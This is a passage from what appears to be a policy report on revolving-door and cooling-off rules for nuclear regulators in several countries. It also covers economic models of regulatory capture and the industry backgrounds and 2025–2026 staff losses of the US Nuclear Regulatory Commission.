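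ASNR also has an ethics commission, as the environmental code provides. Abadie, ASNR's president, signed the decision naming Alain Dorison as its chair on 12 September 2025 (ASNR, 2025). That would be awkward if the commission ever had to judge Abadie's own conflicts of interest.

### Finland

Finland can impose a paid waiting period on officials who leave. Since 2017, its State Civil Servants Act has allowed an agency to require a waiting-period agreement before it appoints someone to a post with access to sensitive information. If the official later wants a job in which that information could bring an unfair advantage, the agency can delay the move. The original limit was six months, during which the official continued to receive the equivalent of their salary. This pay makes the restriction less likely to deter recruits. An official who breaks the agreement can face a contractual penalty.

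The best-known nuclear case predates this law. Jukka Laaksonen headed STUK, the Finnish nuclear regulator, until 2012, then joined Rusatom Overseas, a subsidiary of the Russian state nuclear company Rosatom that sold reactors abroad. *Získat licenci pro Temelín by neměl být problém* ("Getting a licence for Temelín should not be a problem"), a 2014 interview in the Czech technical weekly Technický týdeník, identified him as the subsidiary's vice-president. Temelín is a Czech power plant where Rosatom hoped to build reactors. Laaksonen said that each country had to license a reactor separately, but that regulators from different countries cooperated on the technical assessment.

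A former head of a respected regulator can explain this process to a vendor's customers better than almost anyone, and may also make the vendor's reactors seem safer to them. In December 2013 the Finnish company Fennovoima ordered a reactor from Rusatom Overseas, and STUK, the Finnish regulator, would have to review the reactor. A six-month wait would have ended long before then. Such a wait can make inside information outdated, but it does little to weaken a person's reputation or contacts, and reactor projects last for years.

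### South Korea

South Korea's nuclear regulator is the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission. Under the law that set it up in 2011, people cannot be commissioners if they have worked for a nuclear operator or industry body, or carried out research for one, within the past three years. Commissioners who turn out to be ineligible on these grounds lose their posts.

In South Korea, a general law on public service ethics restricts the jobs officials can take after leaving office. For three years, senior officials may not join companies closely connected with their recent official work unless a government ethics committee approves. An official who violates the ban faces up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 20 million won.

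The ban on research ties has been hard to apply because nuclear companies and institutes pay for much of the research in the field. Kang Jung-min became chairman of the commission in January 2018. He had been a scientist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, and before that a visiting professor at a Korean university, according to IPFM (2018), an international panel of arms-control experts to which he belonged.

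Kang resigned ten months into his three-year term, hours before he was due at a parliamentary audit. Lawmakers were expected to question him there about an allegation that he had received 6.7 million won (about $5,900) in connection with research from before his appointment. Because he resigned, the audit never examined the allegation. Some lawmakers accused him of leaving to avoid scrutiny, the Korea JoongAng Daily reported in *NSSC head resigns before audit*.

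Even if the allegation was true, the sum was small compared with an industry salary. A strict rule can end a regulator's career over a minor tie, and it applies equally to industry insiders and people more critical of the industry. But under a more flexible rule, someone would have had to decide how much industry money was too much, and the government of the day might have made that decision in its own interest.

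The dispute later spread to the commission's outside advisers. In 2020, the lawmaker Lee So-young called for urgent action on their conflicts of interest, according to *Original Plan for Monitoring and Regulation by Nuclear Safety and Security Commission* (Moon, 2020). Members of the commission's expert committee were reportedly still doing research for nuclear operators, including Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, which runs the country's reactors. Even if commissioners have no industry ties, conflicts of interest can remain when they rely on experts who do.

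### Canada

Canada is much more permissive about moves from industry to the regulator. Pierre Tremblay began a five-year term as president of the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) in August 2024. His previous job was president of AECOM Canada Nuclear Services, an engineering company, according to CNSC's *Pierre Tremblay appointed as President of the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission* (2024). Earlier, he rose from trainee engineer to chief nuclear operating officer at Ontario Power Generation (OPG), the country's largest nuclear operator, according to his CNSC biography. His predecessor, Rumina Velshi, had also worked at OPG.

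South Korea's three-year bar would probably have excluded Tremblay. Canada would then have lost someone who had been responsible for operating and maintaining a fleet of reactors and who knew the CNSC from chairing its audit committee from 2017 to 2023. Canada relies on ethics rules and recusal to manage such industry ties. According to the CNSC, commissioners must act impartially, and the government can remove them only for cause. The limit on removal protects commissioners from political pressure, but it also makes it harder to remove one who seems too close to the industry.

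Canada's Conflict of Interest Act restricts what the president of the nuclear regulator can do after leaving office. For one year, a former full-time government appointee may not work for, or join the board of, an organisation with which they had "direct and significant official dealings" during their last year in office. Former appointees may never change sides in a specific case on which they acted for the government. The Lobbying Act also bans the most senior officials from lobbying the federal government for five years after they leave.

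An independent ethics commissioner oversees the Conflict of Interest Act and can waive or shorten the one-year ban. The commissioner can also order serving officials not to deal with someone who has broken the rules. The Act's fines are capped at C$500 and apply to failures such as missing a reporting deadline, not to taking a forbidden job. The main consequence of taking a forbidden job is a critical public report.

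The Act does not cover ordinary CNSC staff, although their terms of employment can set limits. This matters because the people who know a plant best are often not the president or the commissioners. Electricity Forum's *Nuclear watchdog switches sides*, an undated trade report, describes how Jim Blyth, a director-general who had been the CNSC's top safety regulator for power stations, went to work for OPG to revitalize its ageing nuclear plants. The report is weak evidence about how he regulated OPG, but it shows how directly a regulator's expertise can transfer to a licensee.

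### International standards

International standards call for an independent regulator but leave most rules on careers to governments. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty, requires countries to separate the regulator effectively from bodies that promote nuclear energy, but sets no cooling-off period for individuals.

*Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Safety* (GSR Part 1), a 2016 standard from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), requires governments to keep the regulator functionally separate from organisations that could unduly influence its decisions. The regulator must prevent or resolve conflicts of interest. It must also give "special consideration" to recruits from the companies it regulates, and emphasise independence and safety in their training. Training is one of the few measures that address the outlook a recruit may bring from industry, but the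 IAEA does not specify what would count as successful training.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2018 guide GSG-12 recommends how to organise and staff a regulator. INSAG-17, an older paper by the agency's advisory group, deals with independence in regulatory decisions and treats technical competence as one condition for it. A regulator that cannot check a licensee's analysis has to trust it, even if few of the regulator's staff come from industry. On this view, a ban on hiring from industry could make a regulator less independent.

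Surveys by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, show that governments take different approaches to cooling-off periods. In its 2016 report *Being an Independent Regulator*, some of the regulators surveyed restricted the later jobs of their leaders or staff, while others did not. The OECD mostly studies economic regulators in fields such as energy prices, telecommunications and transport. These regulators often have a larger pool of lawyers and economists to recruit from, so a cooling-off period that works for them could cause more trouble for a nuclear regulator.

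### How the systems compare

The employment bans in France, South Korea and Canada make it harder to trade a favour for a job, because the official would have to wait for the job or get permission to take it. They do less about an official who is lenient toward the whole industry in the hope of joining some part of it later, because a ban tied to past dealings rules out only some employers. Britain's rules mention this risk, but they cannot reduce it among ONR employees they do not cover.

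Of the revolving door's harms, the outlook that regulators come to share with the industry is still the least regulated. South Korea keeps recent industry employees off its commission, but three years away from a company may not change how someone thinks after working there for twenty. The table also covers the United States and Japan. Japan's "no-return rule" bars the nuclear regulator's staff from going back to ministries that promote nuclear power.

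| Country | Entry rules | Contact bans | Employment bans | Enforcement | Main harms left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | One-year recusal from a former employer's cases | One year, two years or life, depending on rank and case | Purchasing officials only | Criminal and civil penalties | Softer conduct by officials hoping for behind-the-scenes jobs; shared outlook |
| United Kingdom | Declarations and recusal at ONR | Two years for top civil servants; not automatic for ONR staff | Waiting period of up to two years for civil servants; not automatic for ONR staff | Publicity; no stated penalty | Favours and softer conduct by ONR staff, unless their contracts set limits; shared outlook |
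| France | Recusal by commissioners | Possible as a condition of approval | Three years, for companies the official supervised | Prior review; prison or fines | Softer conduct toward the wider industry; shared outlook |
| Finland | Recusal under general law | No general ban | Paid waiting period, originally up to six months, by agreement | Contractual penalty | Softer conduct by officials willing to wait; later use of contacts; shared outlook |
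| South Korea | Three-year bar on commissioners with industry jobs or research ties | Limits under general ethics law | Three years for related companies, unless a committee approves | Loss of post; prison or fines | Influence of advisers with industry ties; older loyalties |
| Canada | Ethics rules and recusal | Five years for the most senior officials | One year for full-time appointees, after significant dealings | Public reports; no fine for taking a forbidden job | Favours and softer conduct by ordinary staff, unless their contracts set limits; shared outlook |
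| Japan | Guidelines against commissioners with recent industry posts | Two years under general civil service law | No-return rule, for ministries that promote nuclear power | A government commission monitors later jobs | Softer conduct in hope of a company job; shared outlook |

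## Economic theory of how job prospects change a regulator's conduct

Most bans on regulators taking industry jobs are based on the assumption that officials who hope for such jobs will go easy on the industry. Economists have identified conditions under which this would happen, and others under which the same hope makes officials stricter or more expert. Under the second set of conditions, a ban could make regulation worse.

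### Leniency in return for a job

Brezis and Weiss (1997) treat a later job with a regulated company at an unusually high wage as an implicit bribe. The official's government salary does not counter the bribe, because she gets the salary whatever she decides. But she has little reason to trust the company, because she cannot sue it for failing to reward a favour, and it has no obvious reason to pay once it has the approval it wanted.

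In *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, De Chiara and Schwarz (2021) explain that a regulator's expert can trust a company to reward her silence because hiring is public. In their model, a company seeks approval for a new product in every period. The regulator's expert may find evidence that the product is unsafe and can sometimes hide it, at a personal cost, before leaving for another job. The company lasts indefinitely, and each new expert can see how it treated earlier ones. If it ever fails to reward an expert who kept quiet, later experts report everything they find. The company therefore keeps its unspoken promise as long as it cares enough about future approvals.

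The most it can credibly offer, above what the expert could earn elsewhere, is:

δq(1 − η)G / (1 − δqη)

Here G is the company's profit from an approval, q is the chance that the product is unsafe, and η is the chance that the evidence is impossible to hide. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the company values the next period's profit relative to this one's. De Chiara and Schwarz draw their graphs with q = 0.5, η = 0.8, G = 20 and a cost to the expert of 0.5 for hiding evidence. With those values, a company with a δ of 0.9 can offer a premium of about 2.8, far more than the expert's cost. At a δ of 0.2, the premium is only about 0.43, which is less than that cost, so the expert reports honestly.

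Nuclear licensees run plants for decades and deal with the regulator constantly, so they are probably toward the top of that range. If the model is right, an investigator may also find nothing incriminating, because nobody has to make an explicit offer. An official only has to notice which of her former colleagues got good jobs. Later officials don't learn of a secret bribe, so it cannot build the same reputation for the company.

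De Chiara and Schwarz propose letting experts join the industry only if they reported evidence against the company. This restriction would depend on what an official found, unlike the bans in force in France and Canada, which depend on whom she dealt with. It would remove the reward for silence and still let some expertise reach the industry. However, they recognise that a company able to influence its own safety might invest too little in it, since bad findings would make more experts available to hire. They also assume that experts cannot invent evidence, but under this rule a nuclear inspector who wanted an industry job might exaggerate a minor violation.

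### Strictness and skill as a way to get hired

Companies also have reasons to hire officials who are good at their work. *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion* (Che, 1995) describes two ways this could improve regulation. An official may build qualifications that industry values and that also help her regulate. For example, an inspector who studies how reactor control software fails becomes both a better inspector and a more attractive recruit. She may also regulate more aggressively to show companies her ability, since she can demonstrate it by finding an error that a company's own engineers missed but not by approving a weak safety analysis.

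Che's third argument is that a government may do better by tolerating some collusion between officials and companies, because an official has to find a problem before she can make a deal to hide it. In a hypothetical plant with ten hidden defects, an inspector on a flat salary has little reason to look hard, so she finds two and reports both. If she hopes to make deals with the company, she looks harder and finds eight. If half of the deals fall through, she reports four defects instead of two.

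The argument depends on deals failing fairly often. If nine in ten succeeded, the inspector would report fewer than one defect on average. The argument is also a poor guide to nuclear safety, because one concealed defect could matter more than several reported ones, and managers can demand more thorough inspections directly.

*Behind the Revolving Door* (Salant, 1995) makes a different argument for the revolving door, modelling public utilities and their regulators as players in a repeated game. When managers and regulators serve fixed terms that end together, utilities have little incentive to invest, because neither side can rely on the other near the end, when there is no later round in which to reward or punish anyone. With staggered terms and a revolving door, utilities can perform better, provided that each side responds to what happened in earlier rounds.

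Salant's result applies most directly to regulators who set utility prices, which the NRC does not do. A nuclear licensee could face a similar problem if it considered paying for a safety upgrade but feared that new officials would give it no credit. However, the long memory that supports cooperation on such investments also supports the collusion in De Chiara and Schwarz's model.

Strictness meant to impress future employers may not make plants safer either. In a later paper, Brezis models a market for "bureaucratic capital", roughly the knowledge and connections that officials gain in office, and finds that the revolving door leads officials to build up too much of it. If companies pay for this knowledge, an official who writes rules has a reason to make them hard to follow without her help. A long and demanding rule could therefore reflect her career plans as much as the hazard.

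### The outside job as an option

Charles-Cadogan (2026), in *A Regulator's Career Option*, compares the prospect of an industry job to a call option, which is a right to buy something later at a fixed price. An official can give up her present pay in exchange for a share of the company's value, and can ignore the opportunity if it turns out badly. Her gain from moving is:

max(αV − K, 0)

In this formula, V is the company's value, α is the fraction of that value she would receive, and K is the value of her present pay. She holds the option while she is regulating the company, and her decisions affect the option's value.

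Charles-Cadogan calls these decisions regulatory signals. They can include rules, reporting requirements or relaxed enforcement, and companies respond by changing their prices, investment and debt. His illustration sets the company's initial value at 1, α at 0.05 and K at 0.030, so the official's option is initially worth 0.020. As the signal strengthens, the company's value rises by 16% and the option's value rises by 40%, to 0.028. The company's debt rises by 30%, which brings it closer to bankruptcy.

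The official can also benefit from uncertainty. With the same α and K, suppose a risky policy makes the company equally likely to be worth 0.5 or 1.5, so its average value is still 1. If the company does badly, she stays in government and gains nothing, while the public bears the losses she avoids. If it does well, she gains 0.045. Her average gain is therefore 0.0225, slightly more than the 0.020 she could count on before.

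These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates. Charles-Cadogan also says he does not claim that all regulators behave opportunistically. Debt rises because he assumes that the same signal increases both the company's value and its borrowing. His historical examples are banks, where debt is central to the danger. Nuclear safety depends more on maintenance, design and training, although a licensee short of money might neglect all three.

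The model fits some nuclear officials better than others. An inspector who is likely to be offered a fixed salary at a large utility doesn't have anything much like an option on the utility's value. A senior official reviewing a start-up's only reactor design might have something like one if the company pays its executives in shares, because approval could greatly increase the company's value. Charles-Cadogan leaves the design of cooling-off rules to future research. A waiting period would stop the senior official from profiting immediately after the approval, but she would still profit when it ended if the company kept its value.

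### One inspector, two job markets

An example with invented numbers shows how the same ambition can lead to opposite conduct. An inspector earns $120,000 a year and could earn $160,000 at a licensee, where she would expect to stay three years. The move would bring her $120,000 in extra pay. She would need $30,000 to make up for the bad conscience and risk of discipline that come with being lenient, and the same amount to make up for the extra work of being unusually strict and skilled. She would need nothing extra for ordinary inspection.

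| Her conduct | Chance of a job if licensees reward leniency | Expected net gain | Chance of a job if licensees reward skill | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 50% | $30,000 | 10% | −$18,000 |
| Ordinary | 20% | $24,000 | 20% | $24,000 |
| Strict and skilled | 10% | −$18,000 | 50% | $30,000 |

In the first market, leniency gives the regulator an even chance of the extra $120,000. That chance is worth $60,000 on average, or $30,000 after her costs, so leniency is her best choice. In the second market, although her pay, ambition and scruples are the same, leniency is her worst choice and she does best by being strict and skilled.

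Now suppose a one-year contact ban applies to her. In the first market, assume the licensee wants her to lobby her old colleagues. It has little use for her during the ban, so it pays her only $120,000 in the first year. The move is then worth $80,000 in extra pay. Leniency brings her $10,000 after costs, while ordinary inspection brings $16,000, so she returns to ordinary inspection.

In the second market, suppose the licensee wants her to prepare licence applications behind the scenes. The ban does not affect her pay, so strictness is still her best choice. If the job required her to present the applications to the regulator herself, the ban would do harm, because the move would again be worth $80,000 and she would no longer find the extra effort worthwhile.

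The ban also fails to deter leniency if the licensee is rewarding her past conduct and does not need her to contact anyone, or if her second career is long enough. If she expected to stay for five years, the move would be worth $160,000 even with the ban, and leniency would bring her $50,000 after costs, compared with $32,000 for ordinary inspection.

Officials may care more about a one-year ban than this arithmetic implies. *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (ProMarket, 2023) reports that federal employees' salaries cluster just below the level at which the US ban begins, apparently because employees want to protect their options for jobs outside government.

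### What bans cost the regulator

Part of the value of a government job is the career that can follow it. In the example, an inspector who does ordinary work has a 20% chance of $120,000 in extra pay, so a permanent employment ban would cost the inspector $24,000 in expected earnings. A very able engineer with a 50% chance for the same ordinary work would lose $60,000, and a weak candidate with a 5% chance would lose $6,000. The regulator would have to raise its pay by those amounts to keep the job as attractive to each of them, so the ban most deters the people the regulator would most like to hire.

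De Chiara and Schwarz argue that officials may accept lower government pay because they expect better-paid work later. There is some evidence that restricting later jobs has drawbacks. Law and Long (2011) report in *Revolving Door Laws and State Public Utility Commissioners* that commissioners in US states with such restrictions have less expertise and serve shorter terms than those in other states. But a ban would also deter people who planned to use the regulator mainly as a route to a better job.

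Higher government pay would avoid the recruitment problem. It would make the industry job less tempting, although it cannot directly reward an honest decision. If the inspector earned $150,000, she would gain only $30,000 over three years by moving to industry, and leniency would leave her $15,000 worse off after costs. Extra effort to impress an employer would also no longer be worthwhile for her, so the regulator would lose the benefit of that effort unless it rewarded good inspections itself.

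### Capture without a job motive

All of these models assume that officials respond to what they expect to earn. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, argues that this assumption is incomplete, because people also adopt beliefs for reasons they may not notice. Kwak wanted to explain why US financial regulators made so many decisions that suited banks before the 2008 crisis. Many of the regulators probably believed that deregulation was good for the public.

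He calls this kind of influence cultural capture. According to ProMarket, which interviewed him, he argues that regulators are more likely to accept a position from people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social networks. Veltrop and de Haan, in *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head*, similarly argue that financial supervisors' identification with the financial sector is an important cause of capture.

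Kwak thinks the danger is greatest when people admire an industry and its subject is highly technical. Nuclear power is technical, but public admiration for the industry has varied. The nuclear industry also faces organised opponents, whereas Kwak saw little organised opposition to the mortgage industry during the US housing boom.

Cultural capture is difficult to prove because people disagree about what the public interest requires, and because even a disastrous outcome does not prove that a decision was unreasonable when officials made it. In the 1990s, a Citibank customer sued over late fees on her credit card. During the case, the main regulator of national banks proposed a rule that supported the bank, and the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator. Kwak accepts that there was a plausible defence of the rule, even though it looks like a favour to Citibank. Freeing banks from fifty sets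 of state limits might have made credit cheaper.

If Kwak is right, an exit ban would not change the conduct of an inspector who is lenient for these reasons, but moving her to another site or exposing her to informed critics might.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

A low count of violations can result from a lenient inspector or a well-run plant, so the count alone is weak evidence of an inspector's conduct. Comparing inspectors at the same plant, or the same inspector before and after her job prospects change, is more useful. The explanations predict different results for these comparisons.

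| Observation | Leniency to win a job | Strictness to show skill | Shared outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which officials companies hire | Those with lenient records | Those whose findings were demanding and correct | No clear link to past decisions |
| Conduct shortly before an exit move | Softer, especially toward the future employer | More thorough or aggressive | Little change |
| Conduct of officials who never plan to leave | Ordinary | Ordinary | Also lenient |
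| Treatment of companies that never hire officials | Ordinary | Strict if likely employers will notice | Also lenient |
| Effect of a hiring slump or an effective employment ban | Less leniency | Less extra effort | Little change |
| Effect of more years among industry staff | Little change unless job prospects improve | Little change unless job prospects improve | More leniency |

Beyond the predictions in the first column, the career-option model predicts that officials will be most lenient where their decisions can most affect the company's value and the company pays in shares. It also predicts that they will tend to leave when the company's value is high.

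The same person can have more than one of these motives. An inspector might write up many small faults to show her skill but overlook one that would be expensive to fix. She would appear strict in a study that only counted violations.

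## Workforce records and the case for industry experience

Testing these predictions requires knowing who moved, when, and to which employer. At the NRC, this information is easiest to find for the commissioners. Geiger (2026), in *The transformation of the NRC*, classified the earlier careers of all 42 people who had served on the commission by August 2026. Few had worked for the companies the NRC regulates. Geiger's table puts the share with nuclear industry experience at 19%, or eight people, though his text gives 21%, which would be nine.

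### The commissioners' backgrounds

More commissioners have come from politics than from industry. Of the 20 commissioners since 1996, 14 had worked for Congress or the White House, or had been political appointees in an agency involved in nuclear matters. That share was generally around 20% in the NRC's early decades. Technical education has been common throughout, and 74% of all commissioners had at least a bachelor's degree in science, engineering or health physics.

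The present commission has much more industry experience. In August 2026, three of its five members had worked in the industry:

- Ho Nieh, the chairman, was vice president of regulatory affairs at Southern Nuclear, a licensee that runs reactors in Georgia and Alabama.
- Douglas Weaver held similar posts at two vendors, Westinghouse and Holtec, and later ran his own consultancy.
- Matthew Marzano was a reactor operator at Constellation's Braidwood plant in Illinois.

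The other two, Bradley Crowell and David Wright, had no industry experience by Geiger's classification. If his table is right, only five of the 37 earlier commissioners (14%) had any. With five seats, one appointment can change the share by 20 percentage points, so it is too early to call this a trend. But Nieh's term runs to June 2029 and Weaver's to June 2031, so the effect will last for some time. Nieh was still chairman on 12 November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

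Nieh and Weaver have both moved in each direction between the regulator and the industry. Nieh spent more than 20 years on the agency's staff, according to NRC's *Chairman Ho K. Nieh* (2026). He worked as a senior resident inspector and rose to direct the office that licenses and oversees reactors. In March 2021 he joined Southern Nuclear. Just before his appointment to the commission, he was on loan from the company to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a safety body that the US industry set up after Three Mile Island.

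Weaver's career is similar. He worked at the NRC for nearly 20 years, qualified as a resident inspector, and led a branch that planned reviews of new reactors, according to the NRC's *Commissioner Douglas W. Weaver* (2026). He held a senior post when he left in 2012. At Westinghouse he created an internal nuclear safety review board and supported licence amendments for the AP1000, the company's large reactor.

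### Counting the moves

Geiger counts any industry job that a commissioner held before appointment, however long ago. A stricter rule would count only direct moves between the NRC and a licensee, a vendor or a firm that works for them, with no other main job in between.

The table below applies the stricter rule to eight moves by commissioners who have served since 2000. The Shaw Group, which hired Jeffrey Merrifield in 2007, was then one of the largest construction companies in the nuclear industry, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Former NRC Commissioner Moves Through Revolving Door*. ExchangeMonitor's *Round Up* (2025) reports Christopher Hanson's new job.

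| Person | Year | From | To | Direct industry move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey Merrifield | 2007 | Commissioner | Shaw Group | Yes, exit |
| Douglas Weaver | 2012 | NRC staff | Vendors | Yes, exit |
| William Magwood | 2014 | Commissioner | OECD Nuclear Energy Agency | No |
| Ho Nieh | 2021 | NRC staff | Southern Nuclear | Yes, exit |
| Matthew Marzano | 2025 | Senate committee, on loan from a national laboratory | Commissioner | No |
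| Christopher Hanson | 2025 | Commissioner | New York Power Authority, as a consultant | Borderline |
| Ho Nieh | 2025 | Southern Nuclear, on loan to INPO | Commissioner | Yes, entry |
| Douglas Weaver | 2025 | Own consultancy for the industry | Commissioner | Yes, entry |

Five of the eight moves count, three exits and two entries. Marzano has industry experience but did not come straight from the industry. Hanson is hard to classify. President Trump dismissed him in June 2025, and by December New York State's power authority had hired him to advise on financing and developing nuclear energy. The authority was planning a new plant, so it may well need the NRC's approval.

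The five-in-eight figure is not an estimate of how often commissioners move to or from industry, because the table covers only six people, a minority of those who have served since 2000. Moves that drew criticism or ended in a return to the agency are also the easiest to trace.

The rule also leaves out some moves that critics consider harmful. Magwood went to an intergovernmental agency rather than a company, but Friends of the Earth and 33 allies still asked the NRC, in *Revolving doors at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2014), to postpone two votes until he had left, because of his ties to his future employer. Geiger also puts trade associations in the same category as non-profit groups, so a commissioner who had lobbied for the nuclear industry might not count as having worked in it.

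### Records of other agencies and of ordinary staff

In the 1970s, several organisations tried to count revolving-door moves across the US government. *Appropriate Limits on Participation by a Former Agency Official* (Morgan, 1980) brings their results together. The best-known count is in *Serving Two Masters*, a 1976 report by Common Cause, which campaigns for more accountable government. Morgan reproduces its table of nine agencies for 1971–1975. Of the 42 commissioners and agency heads who took office, 22 came from industry. Of the 35 who left, 17 went to a regulated company or a law firm that served such companies. The table does not include the NRC, which opened only in 1975.

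The agencies behind these averages differed widely. Five of the seven commissioners who left the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) took industry jobs, but none of the six who left the Federal Power Commission did. An average across regulators is therefore a poor guide to the NRC, and these figures are also fifty years old.

Commissioners are a small fraction of the officials who exercise discretion. Morgan thought moves below the top level were probably the more important question, but he found little data on them. Common Cause found that 349 of 1,712 senior government employees, about 20%, had come from private industry or law firms.

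Counts of regulators who leave for industry can change a lot depending on which staff they include. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told a Senate committee that only nine of the 99 senior officials who left between 1971 and 1975 had joined regulated firms or advised them. Common Cause found that the count omitted the agency's lawyers because a different department technically paid them. Many of those lawyers had joined law firms with regulated clients. A nuclear count that covered engineers but not lawyers could miss similar moves.

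The GAO, Congress's auditor, tried to study departures in 1978 and concluded that no reliable information existed. At the time, the law did not permit an agency to ask departing employees where they were going. The NRC's directive does not require former staff to register their new jobs, so an outsider would have to piece together their careers from company announcements and professional profiles, which would miss many ordinary engineers and inspectors.

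Even a complete register would not show how anyone behaved. After William Ruckelshaus, a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency, went into private practice, nine lawyers at his firm contacted the agency at least 178 times in 18 months. The Senate committee found that most of these contacts appeared routine, such as requests for public lists or hearing dates.

A consulting firm's study of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) came closer to linking jobs with past cases. It examined 120 lawyers who left the agency over 18 months and found that two-thirds had gone into private practice. Lawyers for companies in FTC proceedings had reportedly recruited 40% of them. This suggests that employers hire officials whose work they have seen, but it doesn't show whether they prefer lenient opponents or formidable ones.

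Nieh's move to Southern Nuclear also fits both explanations. The licensee could equally have hired a former head of the NRC's reactor office to reward leniency or to gain his skills. Separating the two explanations would require evidence about his decisions before he left. Similarly, Geiger writes that nobody has established a link between commissioners' backgrounds and how well they did the job, and that there is no objective way to rate their performance.

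### What an industry career adds

The case for hiring regulators from industry depends on what kind of work the recruit did there. Marzano operated a commercial reactor, the kind of experience the President's Commission found the NRC had lacked before the Three Mile Island accident. He would probably notice if an emergency procedure was too demanding for a crew.

Nieh and Weaver worked in regulatory affairs, the department that handles a company's dealings with the regulator. Those jobs could teach them how companies prepare applications and respond to findings, and which of the NRC's demands cost a lot but add little safety. They did not need the jobs to learn how to inspect or license a reactor, because each already had about 20 years at the NRC. When Weaver joined, Wright, then chairman, said the agency would benefit from Weaver's knowledge of industry, the NRC and the nuclear navy (Nuclear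 News, *The NRC is back to five commissioners*, 2026).

This knowledge is useful, but people gain it in a job that involves arguing the company's side. Someone who has spent years telling the NRC why a requirement is excessive may come to believe it, and may sometimes be right. A former reactor operator could also absorb the industry's outlook, but presenting the industry's case to the regulator would not have been his daily work.

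Engineers can gain reactor experience in the navy without working for a licensee. About 17% of all commissioners had worked in the navy's nuclear propulsion programme, as had three of the present five. Nieh and Marzano taught at a laboratory that trains the navy's reactor crews, and Weaver qualified as a chief engineer at sea. Naval reactors are smaller than commercial ones and serve a different purpose, so this experience is only a partial substitute for commercial experience. Many navy-trained engineers also go to work for licensees, so an inspector recruited from the navy may still have friends at the plants she inspects.

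All of this is about commissioners, who vote on rules and major licences. Inspectors and technical reviewers need detailed knowledge of equipment more than commissioners do.

### The staff who left in 2025 and 2026

The NRC has lost many experienced staff since President Trump took office in January 2025. A ProPublica analysis of staffing data from the NRC and the government's personnel office found that over 400 people had left since then. The losses were heaviest in the teams that handle reactor and nuclear materials safety, and among people with ten or more years' experience. According to Geiger, Crowell gave Congress a higher figure of more than 500 departures during 2025, from a workforce of roughly 2,800. That is about 18% of the agency.

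The agency hired few replacements. Nearly 60 people joined in the first year of the Trump administration, about one for every seven departures ProPublica counted. Nearly 350 had joined in the last year under President Biden.

In May 2026 Crowell told Congress that the most senior and experienced staff had left and that "they'll be replaced by interns and fellows". FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* quoted his testimony and reported that the White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more full-time staff.

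The departures had little to do with the rules on later jobs, which had not changed for ordinary staff. An executive order of May 2025 directed the NRC to reduce its workforce and rewrite many of its safety rules. ProPublica reported that career experts were leaving or being forced out across the government's nuclear offices. One NRC lawyer decided to resign after briefing newly arrived Trump officials, who seemed to him more interested in quick approvals than in the rules. Some of those who left may have joined licensees or vendors, but others will have retired or left the field, so not all the departures count as exit moves.

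Supporters of the changes think the old NRC was too slow. Brett Rampal of Veriten, an investment and strategy consultancy, told ProPublica that the agency had been "frozen in time". In March 2026 the NRC finished a new licensing framework for advanced reactors 21 months ahead of the legal deadline despite having fewer staff, which is evidence of its speed but not of the quality of its work.

The workload could also be drawing staff away from inspections and reviews. In a letter that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published in September, Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray counted 27 rulemakings and changes to 71 guidance documents. They asked Nieh which licensing reviews, inspections or other oversight the agency had deferred or narrowed to make room for this work.

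The former officials in Bowen and Ponangi's discussion disagreed about how soon any harm would appear. One saw no immediate safety concern but thought that decisions made now could cause problems later. Another worried about how the agency would cope with an accident after losing so much experience. Both fears are reasonable, but neither official quantified them.

The shortage strengthens the case for hiring from industry, because companies employ many of the people who could replace a veteran reviewer. But it also increases the risk of industry influence, because an inspector with three years at the agency may defer to a plant manager with twenty years at the plant, and a recruit from industry would have fewer experienced colleagues to question her assumptions.

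Recruiting people from outside the nuclear industry does not guarantee independence either. In the summer of 2025 the administration sent a team to the NRC that included an investor and the president of a software company for estate agents. None of the backgrounds that ProPublica described was in the nuclear industry, and career officials told ProPublica that the new arrivals seemed to have no experience of nuclear policy or law. One member of the team handed out hats from Valar Atomics, a start-up that wanted to build a reactor, and NRC staff objected.

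### Training, hiring or borrowing the skill

The US government argues that moves between government and industry can make its dealings with business more efficient. That argument applies whether a field has thousands of qualified applicants or a few dozen. It is a reason to allow the moves, but it doesn't show that they improve nuclear safety.

Critics focus on officials who must regulate a company that recently employed them. The Congressional Research Service's *Entering the Executive Branch of Government* notes that federal conflict-of-interest law deals mostly with an official's existing finances and relationships, and has only limited rules on past employment. A working group whose proposals appear on the website of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, recommended stronger recusal rules and a power to disqualify candidates whose careers would make it hard for them to be impartial.

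If Nieh left Southern Nuclear in December 2025, the ordinary one-year recusal from its cases would end around December 2026, unless he had agreed to a longer one. He would then have two and a half years left in his term as an NRC commissioner. Extending the recusal to his whole term would disrupt the NRC's work relatively little, because four other commissioners could vote. The same rule would be more disruptive if it applied to a staff specialist whose work nobody else could do.

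A regulator that refused to hire from licensees would have to get the skills it needs another way, such as by training its own staff. The NRC already does a lot of this. Weaver, for example, joined as a reactor engineer and qualified as a resident inspector there. Training can turn a mechanical engineer with no ties to a licensee into an inspector, but it cannot quickly replace people with ten years' experience. New staff also usually learn from senior colleagues, many of whom have just left.

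Another option is to pay more. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 lets the NRC chairman appoint exceptionally well-qualified people directly and offer some of them higher pay. These powers could reduce the need to hire from industry by attracting specialists from universities and national laboratories, but they could equally make it easier to recruit from licensees and vendors. They also cannot do much while the agency is under instructions to shrink.

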